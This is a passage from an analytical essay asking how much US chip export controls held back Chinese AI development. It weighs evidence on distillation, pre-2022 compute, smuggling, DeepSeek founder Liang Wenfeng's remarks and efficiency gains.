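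A critic could argue for a low estimate on the grounds that China is a fast follower. Chinese developers read what American labs publish and can train their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because DeepSeek's early models often identified as ChatGPT in their answers. If China's lag is mainly the time it takes to copy, more chips would shorten it only slightly. Europe and Japan would then be evidence that chips alone don't make a country a good follower.

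This argument is better than the original, but it depends on copying taking little compute. It also leaves open whether China, with more chips, would have tried to lead instead of follow.

### China's position before October 2022

Premise 4 would be more plausible if China had resembled the comparison countries before the controls began. Judging by model size, it was close to one of them, South Korea. Huawei's PanGu-α of April 2021 had up to 200 billion parameters, and HyperCLOVA, which Naver announced in South Korea a month later, had 204 billion. Both were slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, which had 175 billion, but by April 2022 Google's PaLM had 540 billion.

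In Europe, an international team trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. The UAE's Arabic model, Noor, had 10 billion, and no Japanese or Saudi developer had released a model as large as the Korean and Chinese ones. In August 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, which beat GPT-3 on many English tests in their own evaluation. Size is a poor guide to quality, and Epoch's capability index starts only in 2023, but China was probably about level with South Korea, ahead of Japan and the Gulf, and behind the United States.

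China had a clearer lead in research. CSIS reports that before the controls China was publishing nearly as many highly cited AI papers as the United States. China accounted for 28% of the leading authors at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and the United States for 42%. All other countries shared the remaining 30%, so probably no single comparison country came close to China. CSIS also puts leading Chinese firms' spending on data centres close to the American level, and no comparison country had internet companies of that size.

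By mid-2022 High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, had spent about $180 million on two data centres and had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the best AI chips in the world. Only four other Chinese companies, all major technology firms, had that many, so the five together must have had around 50,000 or more. By comparison, the UAE later trained Falcon 180B on at most 4,096 A100s.

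National totals for those years are less reliable. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of China's computing performance, and the number of Chinese systems added to it fell in 2021 and 2022, just before the controls.

Even this record may understate what China could have done with free access, because American restrictions began before 2022. Allen reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in April 2018, but export controls blocked the purchase. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in mid-2019, using TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and Nvidia sold no 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That year the United States temporarily cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei was clearly a serious competitor when it lost its supplier, although using a newer process first does not in itself make a chip better.

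China therefore entered the period of the chip controls with more researchers, money and chips than any comparison country. Those advantages would produce roughly its present lead over Europe and Japan whether the controls were strong or weak. A critic could argue more strongly from South Korea, because China pulled away from it while the controls were in force. But the two countries would probably have diverged anyway, because the boom that followed ChatGPT favored countries with abundant researchers, money and chips.

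### Whether China could have overtaken the United States

Allen and other supporters of the controls reply that, with unrestricted access to chips, China might already be ahead of the United States and might have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. Jimmy Goodrich, an associate at CSIS's AI centre, said of DeepSeek that with more compute, "God knows how capable they would be."

China probably had the money for such a cluster. Allen puts the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so a million chips would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. That is 18% to 43% of Rhodium Group's estimate of Chinese companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. It is a lot for any one company, but the largest platforms could have afforded it with state support, especially if they had started several years ago.

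The early history of the AI boom is the best evidence against a Chinese lead over the United States. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls, and released it in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, 14 months later. For the first seven of those months, Chinese companies could still legally buy H800s, and several already owned thousands of A100s. The chip controls can't explain why an American company had GPT-4 first, and they probably explain only part of why Chinese companies took so long to surpass it.

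Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, described another disadvantage in July 2024. In the interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods. They might need twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in compute used earlier, that fourfold penalty is worth about 11 months:

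*12 × ln(4) ÷ ln(4.6) ≈ 10.9 months*

Allen blames a similar penalty on the weakness of the H800, but in the ChinaTalk translation Liang attributes it to a lack of know-how. Extra chips would not have supplied that know-how directly, though they might have helped indirectly, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. Liang gave a talk to investors two years later, and a Chinese account of it, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), summarises his view that even the talent gap ultimately results from having too little compute for experiments.

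With free access to chips, China would probably be closer to the United States than it is today. To be ahead, Chinese developers would have had to close a gap that existed before the controls and then outspend American companies, whose AI revenue is now about ten times theirs. That could have happened, but there is much less evidence for it than for a narrower gap.

### Liang Wenfeng on money and chips

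Liang's account is especially hard for the critics to dismiss because he runs the company they cite most often. He said in the July 2024 interview that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

He was speaking for DeepSeek, which was unusual among Chinese start-ups because High-Flyer funded it entirely, with no outside investors. He had a commercial interest in looser controls, and it is more flattering to blame a chip shortage for being behind than a lack of ideas. But elsewhere in the interview he said that what Chinese companies lacked for innovation was confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

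A longer statement became public in July 2026, when a transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors circulated online. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The newspaper report *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) says that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for its contents. 虎嗅网 warns that software transcribed the recording, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

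According to the transcript, Liang told the investors that the whole difference between China and the United States, including in talent, models and applications, came down to computing resources. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports him as saying that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, had a twentieth of the Americans' compute and was 12 to 18 months behind. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports the lag as six to 18 months.

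The chip count is believable. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of roughly 25,000 H100s. Its estimate included 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but 30,000 of them were H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's computing power.

The lag also fits the compute figure. A laboratory with a twentieth of the compute, but with today's algorithms, should be about 14 months behind if compute and algorithms together improve nearly 14-fold a year:

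*12 × ln(20) ÷ ln(13.8) ≈ 13.7 months*

China's measured lag in the first half of 2026 was about 6 months, less than half that. Chinese laboratories may use their compute better than this formula assumes, or learn from American models. Liang may also have been comparing DeepSeek with American models that only their developers can test.

By May 2026, money had become a problem too. DeepSeek was completing its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), with Liang himself contributing 40%, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Liang said that even all 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as large as the world's largest. He estimated that the training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 chips, 8% of the Huawei chips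 it would need.

At Allen's prices, 50,000 Nvidia chips would cost at most $3 billion, less than half of what DeepSeek was raising. Liang may have been including the cost of buildings, networks and research. He may also have been including the higher prices that a Chinese company pays for chips it cannot legally import, in which case the controls caused some of the shortage of money.

Liang had a motive for what he said at this meeting too, since a shortage of compute excused DeepSeek's position and gave investors a reason to pay for more. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reads another of his remarks, that the government would not give the company a cent, as probably meant to reassure investors about financial discipline. But he had little reason to think Washington was listening, and telling investors that their money would not be enough is an odd way to raise money. The 2026 statement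 is therefore somewhat better evidence than the famous one from 2024.

Besides chips, he named expert-labelled training data as a constraint, telling the investors that it cost too much for a company with DeepSeek's capital. Later in the meeting he said the main limit on such data was time, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed up the work.

### Weak enforcement

Critics who call the controls weak may mean that too many chips get through, that the controls do little to lower the quality of China's models, or that they do little to limit how many people and companies can use those models. The controls could be weak in one of these ways and strong in another.

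The best guide to enforcement is the smuggling estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which comes with a 90% confidence interval. The paper's figures imply that, through 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production. With that total, the earlier formula for converting compute into time gives a rough estimate of how much time the smuggled chips were worth.

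| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute | Months of compute growth gained |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 19% | 1.7 |
| 660,000 (median) | 35% | 3.4 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 57% | 6.7 |

If the high estimate is right, China got most of its AI compute in violation of American rules, and enforcement was very weak. Even the low estimate amounts to a serious leak. But the smuggling also shows that Chinese buyers wanted more compute than they could get legally and were willing to take risks for it. Heavy smuggling is therefore evidence that chips matter to Chinese developers.

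### The effect on models

Miller wrote in July 2025 that the controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality." He based this on the trend of the previous three years and on benchmarks, which showed Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched. His evidence shows that China kept up, but China might have done much better with more chips, so the small gap to the United States doesn't rule out a large effect from the controls.

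Miller thinks that if the Netherlands had not blocked the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's first extreme ultraviolet machine, SMIC would have received it in 2019, probably bought many more, and by now become a larger producer of advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. Instead, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported around a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. If Miller is right, Chinese models would probably be better without the controls, because laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou would have had a plentiful supply of domestic chips that no American rule could have cut off.

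Miller conceded that the gap in chips might grow over the next year or two as American companies built larger clusters. CSIS expected the controls to have their greatest effect after computing power had grown another ten- or hundredfold. The benchmarks do not yet clearly show a growing effect. Chinese models were about as far behind in the first half of 2026 as they had been on average since 2023.

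A gap in model size may be opening that these scores do not yet reflect. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word they process. Liang put this active part at about 800 billion in the world's largest model and at several tens of billions in China's largest. He also said DeepSeek had always run out of compute long before reaching the point where making a model larger stops improving it. If he is right about the sizes, American laboratories are testing models larger than any Chinese laboratory has the compute to build. The controls may then matter more for the next generation of models than they did for the last.

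### The effect on deployment

A country can be short of chips for deployment even when it has enough to train good models. Miller thinks the controls may have had more effect on deployment, and cites DeepSeek's limits on access in early 2025. But Anthropic also rationed access in 2026, though it faced no export controls, so rationing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused DeepSeek's limits.

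AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. State-owned companies bought many of them and have often run their data centres badly, and many medium-sized centres are not stable enough to serve large models. Idle chips in these centres are little help to DeepSeek, so China can have surplus chips and still lack good clusters. Miller says the controls may have contributed to the waste by making chip purchases a political priority, though he calls the evidence weak.

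Liang told investors that demand, rather than compute, limits DeepSeek's revenue from business customers. He said that raising prices by half, or even doubling them, would barely reduce use, and that cutting them would attract few new customers because everyone can already afford the service. This fits the wide use of AI in China. But Liang was describing current products, and more capable ones that work on a task for hours would need far more compute for each customer.

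The controls' effect is easier to see outside China. When Miller wrote, Chinese companies provided almost no AI computing abroad. The only example he found was an announced plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government then retracted. He attributes this to Huawei's inability to get enough chips made, so the controls on chipmaking tools are more responsible than the ban on buying Nvidia's products. Someone mainly concerned about Chinese influence in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would have good reason to call the controls strong.

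### Whether scarcity made China more efficient

If a shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods, the controls might have hurt China less than the loss of chips alone would have, or even helped it. Brookings made this case in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions.

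The direction of DeepSeek's work partly supports them. Many of its improvements are especially useful on chips with slow connections to one another, such as the H800. Liang also told investors that greater efficiency allowed DeepSeek to train larger models with limited compute.

But scarcity was not the only reason DeepSeek pursued efficiency. One of DeepSeek's best-known methods, multi-head latent attention, needs 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. Liang said in 2024 that it began when a young researcher studied how existing designs had evolved and thought of trying an alternative. CSIS adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, that every leading laboratory pursues efficiency, and that DeepSeek's gains were in line with the industry's earlier trend.

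The broadest evidence is Jin and colleagues' finding that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute. They subtracted the American number of such papers from the Chinese number in each quarter and compared the difference with that in the quarter before the controls. But these are raw counts, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly. Hypothetically, if efficiency papers rose from 100 to 300 in China and from 100 to 200 in the United States, in step with all other AI papers in each country, China's lead would grow by 100 papers even though neither country had shifted its attention. The data also begin in 2022, which leaves only three quarters to establish the trend before October.

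Even if scarcity did spur efficiency, the gain would have to be large to make up for the lost chips. Roughly:

*effective compute = chips × efficiency*

If the controls cut China's chips from 25 units to 10, as in the earlier hypothetical about shares of world compute, China would need methods 2.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had to make up for the loss. Better algorithms already triple the effect of a chip each year, so Chinese engineers would need about ten months of extra progress on top of the normal pace. They would also have to keep that progress to themselves. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, these gains do little to close the gap with the United States, though they could still be valuable to Chinese companies that mainly want cheap models.

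### Solar cells and electric cars

Allen's comparison with solar cells and electric cars also bears on premise 4, because China had free access to foreign technology in both industries. The United States placed no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. German, Japanese and Korean companies were also free to buy such equipment, but China far surpassed them rather than doing about as well.

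Tesla, an American company, directly helped China's electric car industry. It expanded into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. By November 2024, according to a Chinese state newspaper, more than 95% of the parts in its Shanghai factory were local, and over 60 of the suppliers also served Tesla's factories elsewhere. Tesla's competitors now buy from those suppliers and employ many of its early Chinese workers. If AI had developed in the same way, free trade in chips would have widened China's lead over Europe and Japan, and the controls would have set China back considerably.

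But solar cells and electric cars are both famous successes. Petrol cars suggest a different conclusion, because foreign companies built them in Chinese joint ventures for decades without being overtaken by Chinese brands.

Technical difficulty also matters. Naura is a leading Chinese maker of equipment for producing both solar cells and computer chips, yet China dominates the world market only in the solar equipment. Allen attributes the difference mainly to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools, and much less to whether controls were in place. He draws a similar lesson from a 2024 Bernstein Research review of China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips. That progress varied more with the market and the technology than with how strictly the United States applied its controls.

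That is a reason to doubt that China would have mastered advanced chipmaking quickly under free trade. It matters less for AI laboratories, which could have bought finished chips from Nvidia as their American rivals did. Chinese solar and car companies also won largely on price, and a laboratory can't reach the frontier by making a slightly worse model more cheaply.
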